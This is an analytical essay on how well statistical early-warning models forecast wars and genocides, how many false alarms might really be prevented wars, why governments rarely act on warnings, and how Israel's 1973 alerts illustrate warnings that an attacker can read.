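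These warnings are still informative, because war is about 33 times as likely in a country with a warning as in one without. War breaks out after 8 per cent of warnings, or about one in twelve, and in about 0.25 per cent of country-years without one (2 of 786). Whether it makes sense to act on twelve warnings to try to prevent one war depends on what the action costs and how often it works. If a preventive mission costs a hundredth as much as a war and stops one war in four, twelve missions cost 12 per cent of what a war costs and save 25 per cent on average.

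Governments are reluctant to deal with so many warnings, but they can set a higher threshold to receive fewer. Mueller and Rauh put the ratio at about five interventions for each war prevented when the model is more selective, though it then misses more outbreaks. If governments wait until a war has started before intervening to stop it, the ratio improves to about three. The two economists think this gain is too small to justify waiting, because a war is much harder to stop than to prevent. They suspect that the temptation to wait is one reason governments so rarely prevent wars.

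The best-known model of the 2000s gives almost the same ratio. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of scholars funded by the US government, published it in 2010 in a paper by Jack Goldstone and others. It forecasts outbreaks of civil war, genocide and the violent breakdown of governments two years ahead, using only a country's type of political system, its infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and discrimination by the state. *Preventing Civil Wars*, a policy brief from the University of Texas at Austin, gives the counts from a test on the years 1995 to 2004. The model identified 18 of the 21 outbreaks, or 86 per cent, but it issued 251 warnings, and no outbreak followed 233 of them.

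The brief calls this a false positive rate of 93 per cent, meaning that no outbreak followed 93 per cent of the warnings. That is about fourteen warnings for each outbreak. The false warnings covered 19 per cent of the 1,225 country-years without an outbreak, close to the news model's 20 per cent. The brief infers that a government relying on such a model could waste most of its effort, and it recommends that experts study individual countries more closely. That may be good advice, but the brief doesn't count the experts' false positives, so it gives no reason to think they would have fewer.

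### Published forecasts, checked years later

Both of these records come from tests on past years, where researchers can keep adjusting a model until it does well. A forecast published in advance is a stricter test. In 2011, PRIO researchers published the probability of conflict in every country for every year up to 2050, based on poverty, education, population, ethnic composition and past conflicts. *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) compares these forecasts with events up to 2018. If a probability of at least 50 per cent counts as predicting a war, the forecasts predicted 30 per cent of the wars, with false positives at 0.6 per cent. With a threshold of 30 per cent, they predicted nearly 70 per cent of the wars, and false positives rose to 3.5 per cent.

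These figures look far better than the Task Force's, mainly because they cover wars already under way as well as new ones. A forecaster who expects existing wars to continue will be right most of the time without warning about many peaceful countries. The model also anticipated some changes, such as the conflict in Burkina Faso in 2015 and the end of the one in Sri Lanka. It missed the wars in Libya and Syria in 2011 because it had no variable for political upheaval like that in the Arab world that year. Nygård and colleagues conclude that such a model can often predict where war will occur but not in which year.

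The model put the chance of civil conflict in the United States at about 10 per cent in each year since 2010. Even at that rate, the chance of nine peaceful years in a row was at least 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent.

Genocide is rarer than civil war, with a new one beginning in about 0.5 per cent of country-years. In August 2012 the Atrocity Forecasting Project, a research group based in Australia, published a list of the 15 countries, out of 142, most at risk of a new genocide or politicide between 2011 and 2015. Politicide is the mass killing of people for their political allegiance. The forecast used data only up to 2010. In *Genocide Forecasting*, Goldsmith and Butcher later checked the list against events. By the Task Force's records, only two genocides or politicides began in those five years, in the Central African Republic in 2013 and in Iraq in 2014. The Central African Republic was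 at the top of the list, at a time when most experts were not yet worried about it. Iraq was not on the list, so the other 14 warnings were false positives.

Two events are too few to judge a forecaster by, so Goldsmith and Butcher added two other measures. The list included four of the nine countries that Genocide Watch, a campaigning organisation, moved up to its "extermination" stage in those years. It also included four of twelve countries that the UN's special advisers on genocide had warned about. Their own table of events also shows a UN warning about Burundi, which was on the list, and this would make it five of thirteen. A random list of 15 countries would have included about a tenth of each group, so the project clearly had some skill. But the UN figure mostly measures whether statisticians and UN advisers worried about the same countries. If the advisers warned about a country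 on the list, it would count as a success even if that country then avoided genocide.

| Forecasts | Event | Share caught | Share of other cases with a warning | Warnings per event caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and Rauh, news model | New civil war within a year | about 90% | 20% | 12 |
| Task Force model, 1995–2004 | New instability within two years | 18 of 21 | 19% | 14 |
| Atrocity Forecasting Project, 2011–2015 | New genocide or politicide within five years | 1 of 2 | 10% | 15 |
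| PRIO, 2010–2018, threshold 50% | Conflict, new or continuing | 30% | 0.6% | – |
| PRIO, 2010–2018, threshold 30% | Conflict, new or continuing | nearly 70% | 3.5% | – |

A model's record in one decade may not hold in the next. When political scientists later re-ran the Task Force model over a longer period, they found that its predictive power peaked between 1995 and 2004, the decade on which its makers had tested it, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline. The model rated partial democracies with bitter factional politics as the most dangerous countries, and the causes of instability seem to have shifted since. PRIO's model had similar trouble. It missed broad regional shifts and did worse on minor conflicts than on major wars, according to *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk, 2021).

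Some of this drift may be luck, because there were only 21 outbreaks in ten years, and two more misses would have lowered the Task Force's score from 86 to 76 per cent. A model would also look worse if governments prevented some of the wars they were warned about. Mueller and Rauh retrain their model every month, which helps it adapt, but it can learn about a new cause of war only after that cause has produced some wars.

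### Continuing wars and new ones

Countries that have recently had a war are much more likely to have another, a pattern researchers call the conflict trap. Mueller and Rauh found that in the month after deaths stop, the chance of new ones is close to 40 per cent, and that almost 90 per cent of outbreaks come within two years of the previous violence. Their definition exaggerates the pattern, because a single death counts as conflict and a month without one ends it, so many of these outbreaks are the same war after a pause. But the risk is far lower in countries with a long peace, at about 0.2 per cent a month once more than ten years have passed since the last death.

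Researchers often compare forecasts using the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen country where violence is about to break out than to a randomly chosen one where it isn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Mueller and Rauh tested three versions of their model on the years from 2005 to 2020: one with only the conflict history, one with only the newspaper topics, and one with both.

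| Version | AUC, all cases | AUC, countries with no conflict deaths for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history only | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Newspaper topics only | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across all cases, forecasts based on three measures of past violence do as well as forecasts that also use four million newspaper articles. In countries that have long been at peace, those three measures are almost useless, and all the predictive skill comes from the articles. Before outbreaks in those countries, newspapers carried nearly twice as much coverage of terror as in other months, and less coverage of subjects such as trade and the economy.

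An AUC of 0.79 is impressive for long-peaceful countries, but the warnings are still hard to use. Suppose a model could catch 90 per cent of outbreaks in these countries with a false positive rate of 20 per cent, which is better than the newspaper model manages. If the chance of an outbreak is 0.2 per cent a month, 10,000 country-months would contain 20 outbreaks. The model would catch 18 of them and give 1,996 false warnings, or about 112 warnings in total for each outbreak caught. Prevention would also do the most good in these countries, since it would keep them out of the conflict trap altogether.

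VIEWS has run two contests that show how hard it is to beat simple rules. In the first, researchers predicted changes in the number of deaths, and on common measures most of their models did worse than one that always predicted no change. For the 2023/24 challenge, 13 teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts, covering 2018 to 2023 and the twelve months from July 2024, which were still in the future. Some used neural networks or large collections of decision trees. In February 2025, with the contest still running, PRIO reported that its own benchmark, Conflictology, was leading the rankings for both countries and grid squares. Conflictology uses a place's death tolls from recent months as its range of possible future tolls, so it cannot predict war in a place that has been at peace. It scores well because the level of violence in most places changes little. A more complex model could still be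 better at predicting the few outbreaks that matter most, but an overall average would barely show it.

According to PRIO (2025), VIEWS correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. Such forecasts are useful to an aid agency deciding where to send supplies. But most of the deadliest wars last for years, so copying the previous year's list would also have got many of the countries right. PRIO doesn't compare VIEWS with that method.

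Corrado Scognamillo, of the UN Development Programme's crisis-risk unit, told The Economist that his team finds only three public models useful, including VIEWS and CAST, and only where conflict has already begun. He considers all of them unreliable for predicting new conflicts.

### The forecast for 2026

Late in 2025, PRIO forecast battle deaths for 2026 using deaths recorded up to October. It expected 28,300 in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and the Palestinian territories, 4,300 in Sudan, 2,000 in Pakistan and 1,900 in Nigeria. The other five places on its list of ten were Ethiopia, Somalia, Syria, Yemen and Burkina Faso, with between 1,200 and 1,800 each. All ten were already at war or had recently been. The forecasts for the three largest wars were well below the tolls Uppsala had recorded in the first ten months of 2025, partly because the model allowed for the chance that a war would end.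 PRIO acknowledges that its forecasts tend to be conservative.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and fighting between Israel and Hezbollah resumed in Lebanon. Neither Iran nor Lebanon was among PRIO's ten. Estimates of the number killed in Iran now range from about 3,400 to 7,650. Provisional Uppsala figures that Our World in Data republished in August put deaths from state-based conflict in Lebanon above 4,000 by the end of June, more than three times what PRIO expected in Burkina Faso in the whole year. Iran and Lebanon will almost certainly be among the ten deadliest countries of 2026, which would leave VIEWS with at most eight right.

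PRIO's estimates for wars already under way were mixed. By the end of June, Nigeria had between 1,376 and 1,814 deaths, close to the 1,900 that PRIO had forecast for all of 2026. Yemen had fewer than 180, against a forecast of 1,300, though the fighting there has since escalated. These counts are provisional, and Uppsala often raises them later.

Iran's absence from the ten doesn't mean that the predicted chance of war there was zero. The list ranks countries by expected deaths, an average over all possible outcomes. A one-in-ten chance of a war killing 5,000 people would add only 500 to Iran's average, and it would still rank well below Burkina Faso. The list alone would not reveal such a risk, and Hegre and colleagues give this as their reason for publishing the whole range of possible death tolls.

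Before the war, human analysts at ACLED described Iran and the United States as back on the edge of war and considered how repeated strikes might grow into a longer campaign. They could follow threats and military movements that a model using October's death counts could not include. But they said the central uncertainty was how far Washington would go, and they warned that President Trump's decisions might not follow the usual logic of escalation. Their assessment is hard to score because it gives no probability. A fair comparison with VIEWS would also have to include every other crisis that analysts described as close to war but that ended without one.

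## How many of the wars that did not come were prevented

If a model gives about twelve warnings for every new war it correctly predicts, about eleven of them are not followed by war. Defenders of the model can reply that some of those eleven would have been followed by war if nobody had acted, and in some cases this must be true. How many of the eleven prevention can explain depends on how often people act on a warning and how much their action reduces the danger.

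### An upper limit

Suppose that the chance of war after a warning is *r* if nobody acts. Somebody acts on a share *a* of the warnings, and acting removes a share *e* of the risk. As a share of all warnings, the wars that nobody tried to stop come to *r*(1 − *a*), and the wars that broke out despite an effort to stop them come to *ra*(1 − *e*). Added together, they give

*h* = *r*(1 − *ae*)

where *h* is the share of warnings that war follows. The averted wars are the difference between *r* and *h*.

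Only *h*, the share of warnings followed by war, is on record. If it is one in twelve, 100 warnings are followed by about 8 wars and 92 false positives. If somebody acts on one warning in five and halves the risk each time, *ae* is 0.1, and *r*, the risk without any action, is 8.3 ÷ 0.9, or about 9.3 per cent. There would then have been 9.3 wars instead of 8.3, so about one of the 92 false positives was an averted war and the other 91 were false alarms.

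Suppose, far more generously, that somebody acts on every warning and that acting on it removes 70 per cent of the risk. The risk without action would then be 28 per cent, and about 19 of the 92 false positives would be averted wars, but nearly four in five would still be false alarms.

| Share of warnings acted on | Share of risk removed | Risk if nobody had acted | Averted wars per 100 warnings | False alarms per 100 warnings |
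|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 9% | 1 | 91 |
| 50% | 50% | 11% | 3 | 89 |
| 100% | 50% | 17% | 8 | 83 |
| 100% | 70% | 28% | 19 | 72 |
| 100% | 90% | 83% | 75 | 17 |

For averted wars to make up even half of the false positives, action would have to remove about 85 per cent of the risk after every warning. The bottom row also requires that war would have followed five in six of the warnings if nobody had acted. That is hard to believe, because it would make the model far better at identifying danger than its makers have ever claimed.

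These figures are illustrative and rest on assumptions. The formula treats every warned country as equally dangerous, but governments choose where to act. If they choose the most dangerous countries, they will avert more wars than the formula gives, but no more than if they acted on every warning. If action halves the risk, then on average one war breaks out in a country where somebody acted for every war averted. Only 8 wars broke out in all, so governments would have averted at most about 8.

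The formula also counts each warning separately, and a country in chronic danger gets one every year, so one averted war can produce several false positives. No government received the warnings behind the twelve-to-one figure, so *a* must here mean the share of warned countries where somebody acted on the same danger for other reasons, such as embassy reports.

How strictly we define action matters less, because the number of averted wars depends on the product of *a*, the share of warnings that somebody acts on, and *e*, the average effect of acting. If an envoy's visit counts, somebody acts on nearly every warning, but the average effect is small. If only troops or a large aid programme count, the average effect is bigger, but few warnings are acted on. The product therefore changes much less than either *a* or *e*.

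### How often a warning leads to action

Nobody seems to have published a count of warnings that led to serious preventive action, so one in five is a guess. Most people who study the warning-response gap would probably say it is too high. Monnier, Benett and colleagues write in *Warning Without Response* that early-warning systems "rarely catalyse timely political action". Officials ask for more data before they commit, and they are busy with crises that have already broken out. In many places there is also nobody to respond, even when the data suggest that a conflict is about to start.

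The European Union has a system built to avoid this. *The Power and Limits of Data for Peace* (Bressan, 2024) describes how a statistical model ranks countries by risk each year, diplomats and intelligence analysts add what they know, and senior officials choose ten priorities from a list of twenty. EU staff then follow each country for more than two years, but they usually get no extra money, and the EU's delegation in the country doesn't have to carry out their recommendations. Most of the money that the EU and its member states label as prevention goes to crises already under way. The EU increased this spending in Georgia only after the 2008 war, despite specific outside warnings, and made no serious preventive effort in Mali before 2012 or in Burkina Faso before 2015. Bressan can compare the spending only with public warnings, because the EU doesn't publish its list of priorities.

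The political scientists Charles Call and Susanna Campbell think the reluctance has rational causes. In *Is Prevention the Answer?* (2018) they note that by some accounts governments have spent a hundred times as much on responding to crises as on preventing them. Prevention has no deadline, so busy ministers put it off. It also means interfering in another country's politics, which uses up influence they could use on a war already in the news. The psychologist Paul Slovic adds that people's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of lives at risk, and that leaders whose aims conflict choose the one that is easiest to defend. His example is President Obama, who acknowledged the humanitarian case for acting in Syria but said his bottom line was American security.

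On these accounts, governments hear the warnings and decline to act. The political scientist Christoph Meyer and his colleagues doubted that the warnings were as plentiful or as good as people say. In a three-year project called Foresight, they interviewed officials in governments and international organisations about crises including Kosovo, Macedonia, Darfur and Georgia (Duck of Minerva, *Conflict prevention and early warnings*, 2011). Their book, *Warning about War*, treats a warning as an attempt to persuade, which can fail.

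In an essay for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (2022), Chiara De Franco, one of Meyer's co-authors, describes what makes a warning effective. It has to be specific about what will happen and why that matters to the recipient. The warner and the recipient have to know and trust each other, so the most effective warners tend to be senior officials who know whom to approach and when. The warning also has to fit with what the recipient hears from others. It can come too early to be useful, because the recipient is already busy with current wars. De Franco found that none of the bodies she studied, including the British and American governments, the UN and the EU, had adequate ways for warners and decision-makers to meet regularly and talk openly.

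Rwanda is the hardest test of this view, because many people think everyone saw the genocide coming. The encyclopedia kept by UIA, a research body in Brussels, lists the obvious signals as hate radio aimed at Tutsis, the training of militias and killings sponsored by the government. But signs of danger like these become a warning only when somebody tells a decision-maker what they mean. *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) examines the sources that other writers cite and concludes that most of them contain no warning, and that the picture at the time was more ambiguous than it looks to people who know the outcome.

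The best-known warning was a cable that Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, sent to New York on 11 January 1994. He reported that an informant had orders to register the Tutsis of Kigali, probably for their extermination, and had said his men could kill a thousand of them in twenty minutes. Dallaire proposed to seize the militia's weapons, and UN headquarters refused. In the same cable, he expressed reservations about the informant's sudden change of heart and mentioned that it could be a trap. Meyer and his colleagues are therefore right that the cable was less clear at the time than it appears in hindsight. But the reply from New York shows that officials understood what Dallaire wanted to do and were afraid to let him do it, three months after eighteen American soldiers had died in a raid in Somalia. The unclear warning and the fear of acting both seem to explain the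 refusal.

It is much harder to blame ambiguity for what happened in El Fasher, the last city the Sudanese army held in Darfur. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the army since 2023, besieged the city for about 18 months, took it on 26 and 27 October 2025 and massacred civilians, mainly from the Zaghawa and Fur communities. UN investigators reported in the UN Human Rights Council's *Sudan* (2026) that people had repeatedly and explicitly identified the risk of mass atrocities since mid-2024, and that no party took effective measures to protect civilians. The UN Security Council had demanded an end to the siege in June 2024. The investigators also count a Security Council statement of 30 October 2025 as a warning, though the city had already fallen.

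Other warnings were quite specific. In *International Community Has Clear Duty To Act* (2025), a speech given three weeks after the massacre, UN human rights chief Volker Türk recalled that his office had issued more than twenty statements on el-Fasher in a year and had predicted a bloodbath if the city fell. In August 2025 Yale researchers used satellite images to show that the besiegers had built more than 31 kilometres of earth walls around the city, which kept people from escaping. Nathaniel Raymond, who runs the Yale team, told British MPs in June 2026 that he had been warning the Foreign Office for over two years and had held two dozen private meetings, according to Novara Media's *David Lammy ‘Could Have Prevented Genocidal Massacre in Sudan’*. He had predicted one of the largest mass killings of the century. Estimates of the dead range from several thousand civilians, the figure UN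 officials gave in AP's *UN experts say destruction by Sudan’s rebels in el-Fasher* (2026), to more than 60,000, reported by Novara.

Raymond had the evidence, specific claim and regular access to officials that De Franco recommends, but they weren't enough. The British government responded, but weakly. *UK aid to Sudan*, a report by the UK's aid watchdog, ICAI, published the month the city fell, found that the Foreign Office had chosen the least ambitious option available for protecting civilians. Six months later, ICAI (2026) reported that the UK had expanded this work and was giving Sudan more high-level attention. The American warnings of a Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022 were also public and correct, and governments still did too little in time, as The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* argues.

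Türk called the atrocities in El Fasher "foreseen and preventable". The record shows that they were foreseen. Whether they were preventable depends on whether outside governments could have made the besiegers stop, which hardly anyone tried to do.

### How much of the risk action removes

Many UN member states are unsure that prevention works. The Igarapé Institute's *Forecasting dividends of conflict prevention 2020 2030* (2020) reports that diplomats find it hard to justify spending on prevention without tangible returns to show taxpayers.

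The best evidence comes from peacekeeping. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna compared countries with and without peacekeepers after civil wars. A simple comparison shows little difference, because peacekeepers tend to go where peace is most fragile. Once Fortna allowed for that, peacekeepers appeared to cut the risk of another war by more than half. In 2019 Håvard Hegre, the political scientist behind VIEWS, and two colleagues simulated what would have happened between 2001 and 2013 if the UN had spent 200 billion dollars on missions with strong mandates. They estimated up to two-thirds less major conflict than with no peacekeepers.

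So 70 per cent, the figure in the generous example, is about the most that anyone has claimed for a large and expensive programme. But peacekeepers usually arrive after a ceasefire, once both sides have agreed to let them in. The twelve-to-one ratio concerns new wars, and governments rarely accept foreign troops because a model predicts that a war may start. Fortna's figure may therefore be far too high for a country still at peace.

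Mediators can go to such countries and cost much less, but their effect is less certain and may not last. Kyle Beardsley found in *The Mediation Dilemma* (2011) that mediation makes peace more likely in the short run, but the resulting agreements often break down later, especially if the mediator pressed the parties into them. If a warning covers only the next year, a war that mediation delays by two years counts as averted.

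*The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimates that a dollar spent on prevention returns between 26 and 75 dollars in countries without recent violence, and as much as 103 dollars in high-risk countries that have had recent violence. An earlier World Bank estimate was 16 dollars.

The economists divide countries into stages of risk, from very low risk to high violence, and use past data to estimate how often a country moves between stages in a quarter. In a simplified four-stage version, a country at very low risk has a 97 per cent chance of staying there. A country in high violence has to pass through the high-risk stages before it can return to very low risk. Prevention saves money mainly by keeping countries out of this conflict trap. The economists count the lost output, deaths, refugees and emergency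 aid that the world avoids as benefits, and value each life at 900,000 dollars.

They assume that a policy makes moves towards conflict 10 per cent less likely, that governments can act within three months of a forecast, and that prevention costs at least three dollars per person a year, with higher costs where more deaths are likely. If they had assumed that prevention has no effect, the return would have been zero, however expensive wars are. The estimate therefore shows what prevention is worth if it works, but it cannot be evidence that it works. Monnier and colleagues write that the paper "found" this return, which makes it sound measured.

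Mueller and colleagues defend the 10 per cent as cautious, and they have some evidence. They compared countries whose budget balance improved unexpectedly with others that had looked equally likely to see violence, and found 9 per cent fewer deaths after a large improvement, which is close to the effect they had assumed. Paying for such an improvement with grants would cost about 10 dollars a head in Chad and 100 in Libya, but they reply that the grants would bring other benefits and that the returns would justify a far higher price than three dollars. IMF lending programmes appeared to lower the likelihood of violence by between 1.5 and 4 percentage points. If the risk had been 20 per cent, for example, that would remove between 8 and 20 per cent of it. A footnote cites other work by Mueller and Rauh suggesting that interventions can reduce violence by close to 50 per cent. That work deals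 with power-sharing agreements, and leaders who sign one may already have decided to stop fighting.

If governments acted on every warning and removed 10 per cent of the risk, they would avert about one war for every 100 warnings. Prevention could still pay at that rate. For a country the size of Pakistan, the economists put the cost of early measures at 164 million dollars a quarter and the cost of intervening at the height of a war at 9.45 billion. The highest estimates of the return on prevention are therefore compatible with about 99 in 100 false positives being false alarms.

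Acting also makes sense less often when it achieves less. In Mueller and Rauh's model of a government that tries to keep its costs down, the best policy when interventions are weak is to intervene less often and only in the few countries at highest risk. If ministers think that little can be done, they will act on few warnings, and *a* and *e* will both be small.

Clionadh Raleigh, who founded ACLED, goes further in her essay for the Holocaust museum. She points out that everybody knows where today's conflicts are, but that knowing makes little difference to whether anyone responds. Organisations that receive a warning are rarely trying to prevent violence. They want to know whether the roads will be open and how many guards to hire. By this account, most apparent responses to warnings are preparations, which may save lives but don't change the chance of war. Raleigh concludes that researchers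 should study particular conflicts in detail instead of building global models. Her argument may hold for aid agencies, but she overlooks the foreign ministries and UN envoys whose job is prevention, some of whom have succeeded.

### Three successes

In November 1992, with Croatia and Bosnia at war, President Kiro Gligorov of Macedonia asked the UN for observers because he feared the fighting would spread to his country. The Security Council agreed in December, and about a thousand soldiers, some of them American, went to watch the borders with Serbia and Albania. It was the UN's first mission to a country where there had been no war. Macedonia stayed at peace throughout the mission and was the only republic to leave Yugoslavia in those years without fighting.

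The warning clearly led the UN to send soldiers to Macedonia, but it is less clear that the soldiers kept the peace. The Yugoslav army had left peacefully in the spring of 1992, months before they arrived, and Serbia was preoccupied elsewhere. But when Yugoslav soldiers occupied a hill on the disputed border in 1994, the UN commander negotiated their withdrawal, which might have been much harder if the UN had not been there.

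The mission's end is the closest thing to an experiment, because the soldiers left for reasons unconnected with the danger. China vetoed the mission's renewal in February 1999, weeks after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan. Two years later ethnic Albanian insurgents fought the Macedonian army for several months. The timing is consistent with the mission having prevented war, but the Kosovo war had since left the region full of weapons and experienced fighters, and NATO troops had moved into Macedonia. The insurgency also came from inside the country, while the UN soldiers were there mainly to deter an attack from outside.

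Kenya's 2013 election was a different kind of success, since the danger was mass violence rather than full-scale war. Violence after the disputed election of December 2007 killed more than 1,100 people and drove hundreds of thousands from their homes. Before the next vote, many think tanks and human rights groups warned that it could happen again. Kenyans adopted a new constitution, reformed the courts and set up local peace committees. Phone companies blocked messages that incited violence, and foreign donors paid for much of the peace work. Uhuru Kenyatta won with 50.07 per cent of the vote. His rival, Raila Odinga, challenged the result in the Supreme Court and accepted its ruling, and few people died.

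The new court probably mattered, because Odinga had refused to go to the old one in 2007. The rival explanation is the alliance between Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, and William Ruto, a Kalenjin, who ran together in 2013. Much of the worst killing after the 2007 election had been between their two groups in the Rift Valley. The International Criminal Court had charged both men over that violence, and many observers think the charges drove them together. If so, an outside response did help to keep the peace, though not in the way the prosecutors intended. Ethnic fighting was also unlikely in the peaceful election of 2002, because both main candidates were Kikuyu. In 2017 Kenya had the same national court and many of the same peace programmes, but dozens of people died after the vote, most of them killed by the police.

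Call and Campbell's example of successful diplomacy is Burkina Faso. In October 2014 crowds forced out President Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled for 27 years. The next day envoys from the UN, the African Union and the West African regional body flew in together and helped to start talks on a transition. Call and Campbell write that this prevented mass violence. No early-warning system was needed, because protesters had already set fire to the parliament. They do not compare Burkina Faso with similar countries where no envoys came, so their evidence is only that the envoys came and mass violence did not follow. Elections were held in 2015, but Islamist insurgents had begun to attack from across the border with Mali, and by the end of the decade the country was at war. A 2014 warning of civil war would therefore count as a false positive if it covered one year but as correct if it covered ten.

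## Warnings that an attacker can read

An invasion is one government's decision, and that government watches its target closely, whereas a civil war grows out of the choices of thousands of people, most of whom have never seen a forecast of it. If the target's spies learn of a planned invasion and its army mobilises, the attacker sees the tanks moving up and may postpone. The defender has then paid for a mobilisation without being attacked, and whoever gave the warning looks mistaken. Intelligence services face this problem constantly, but it hardly arises for a statistical system such as VIEWS, because nobody plans a war around its forecasts.

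A small game shows how the record can mislead. Suppose that an attacker gains 3 points by striking an unprepared army and loses 6 by striking one on alert. Mobilising loses the defender 1 point, and an attack does 50 points more damage if her army is unprepared. If the attacker must decide before he knows whether the defender will mobilise, he will strike only if he thinks the chance of an alert is below one in three. The defender will mobilise only if she thinks the chance of an attack is above one in fifty. Neither can always make the same choice, because if she always mobilised, he would stop attacking, and she would then stop mobilising. In equilibrium, she mobilises in a third of all scares and he strikes in one out of fifty. This means that 49 out of 50 mobilisations are followed by no attack, but if she stopped mobilising, he would soon attack.

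If the attacker can see whether the army is on alert, he waits while it is and strikes when it isn't. Every mobilisation then looks unnecessary, and every attack is a surprise.

### Israel's alert in the spring of 1973

Israel had taken Sinai from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967. Most of its soldiers were reservists, whom the government couldn't keep in uniform for long without stopping the economy, so it relied on military intelligence to warn of war in time to call them up. Intelligence officers assumed that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called these assumptions the "conception".

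In November 1972, agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the chance that Egypt would try to cross the Suez Canal was "close to zero". According to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, news came in the following weeks that Sadat had dropped the plan for the moment.

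The next reports, in the spring of 1973, were more alarming. Several sources, including Ashraf Marwan, a confidant of Sadat who spied for the Mossad, said that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Zeira again thought war unlikely, and Shalom (2024) cites his assessment at a government meeting on 24 April as an example of the conception at work. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared for war anyway. In an alert called Blue-White, they called up some reservists and moved units closer to the fronts. May passed without an attack, the army ended the alert in August, and Zeira seemed to have been right.

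### The war of 6 October

By then Sadat had given up waiting for better aircraft. He planned a limited war, which the conception did not account for. His army would cross the canal under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles and hold a strip of Sinai long enough to force negotiations.

On 13 September Israeli pilots shot down 12 Syrian warplanes. When Syrian tanks then massed near the Golan Heights, Zeira's officers concluded that Syria feared another Israeli strike. They took the Egyptian build-up along the canal for one of Egypt's annual exercises. King Hussein of Jordan, who had met Sadat and the Syrian president in Cairo that month, flew secretly to Israel to pass on what he had learned, as Brookings' *Enigma* describes.

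Israeli leaders acted on some of this. Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, uses the official inquiry's report to show that Dayan took the danger on the Golan seriously from 24 September, when the general in command there told him that Syrian armour was massing at an unprecedented rate. Dayan visited the front two days later, and the army sent a second armoured brigade, which raised the number of tanks from 77 to 177. Ben-Zvi concludes that the worst mistake was misjudging what the Arab armies could do, rather than what they intended. Israeli generals expected to hold even if war came.

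On 5 October military intelligence listed many signs of attack in a review but judged the probability of war to be low. Elazar still put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines (Even 2019, *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*), but he did not yet have the reserves. That night Marwan met the head of the Mossad, Zvi Zamir, in London. Zamir then reported that Egypt and Syria would attack together towards evening on 6 October, the Jewish fast of Yom Kippur (Israel State Archives, *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*). Israel began calling up its reserves on the morning of the 6th, and the attack came at about two in the afternoon. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

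Marwan had put the chance of attack at 99 per cent, with the remaining 1 per cent in case Sadat changed his mind. Ynetnews reports that he also thought Israel could still prevent the war by planting press stories to show the Egyptians that it knew of the plan and was ready. If Meir had done so and Sadat had held back, Marwan's most accurate forecast would probably have been recorded as another false alarm.

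### Did the alert deter Egypt?

For decades, most Israelis believed that Egypt and Syria were about to attack in the spring and that Blue-White deterred them. If so, the warnings were about a real attack, and Zeira got the credit for an outcome that Dayan and Elazar had produced by ignoring him.

The historian Yoav Gelber disputes this in *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013). He uses Egyptian memoirs to argue that no attack was due in May, and the minutes of Israeli meetings to show that the government and the generals did not think war was imminent either. According to Gelber, the reservists had come for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem, and the other measures could not have had any effect for months. He attributes the excitement to the arrival of Libyan Mirages and Iraqi Hunters in Egypt in April, which meant that Egypt now met the conception's condition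 for war. The government responded by telling the army to be ready at the end of the summer, which was when the war came, but the army ignored the instruction when the time arrived.

Other explanations for why Egypt did not attack in May give Israel no credit. According to *We Will be Two Ismails*, a historical account of the Soviet part in the war, the American statesman Henry Kissinger took credit for getting the Soviet Union to make Sadat wait until after a summit in June, although Egypt and Syria had already settled on October. Sadat claimed in his memoirs that he had never meant to attack in May and had staged the preparations to make Israel mobilise for nothing. But after his surprise attack succeeded, he had good reason to present earlier delays as deliberate deception.

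The deterrence version is true only if Sadat was ready to attack in May and changed his mind when he saw the alert. Marwan's reports support the first part, but the main evidence for the second is the order of events, and attackers often postpone for reasons unrelated to the other side's alert. Cynthia Grabo's article *Strategic Warning*, based on her long career as an American intelligence analyst, reports that attackers postponed about 44 per cent of 162 planned attack dates, mostly because of weather or administrative trouble. Gelber also uses minutes that show what Israeli leaders thought at the time, while the usual version relies on what they remembered afterwards. His argument about May is probably stronger, though Israeli minutes can't show what Sadat would have done if Israel had done nothing.

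Even if no attack was coming in May, the alert had some value. The Israeli military historian Azar Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, points out that the army moved a reserve armoured brigade to a camp nearer the front during Blue-White, ready for rapid mobilisation. He argues that this brigade and the tanks sent in the autumn saved the Golan Heights. Most of the credit must go to the autumn reinforcement, which had nothing to do with Blue-White, and to Marwan's last warning. Still, the warning of war in May, which was wrong about the month but right about the year by Gelber's account, left Israel better prepared in October.

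### Handel's paradoxes

The Israeli-born strategist Michael Handel drew pessimistic general conclusions from the case in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (1977). He summed them up in a set of paradoxes, which he added to in later work.

He called one of them the self-negating prophecy. News of a coming attack leads the defender to mobilise, the enemy then delays or cancels the attack, and nobody can tell even afterwards whether the mobilisation was necessary. This is a self-defeating forecast falsified by an opponent, who may try again later.

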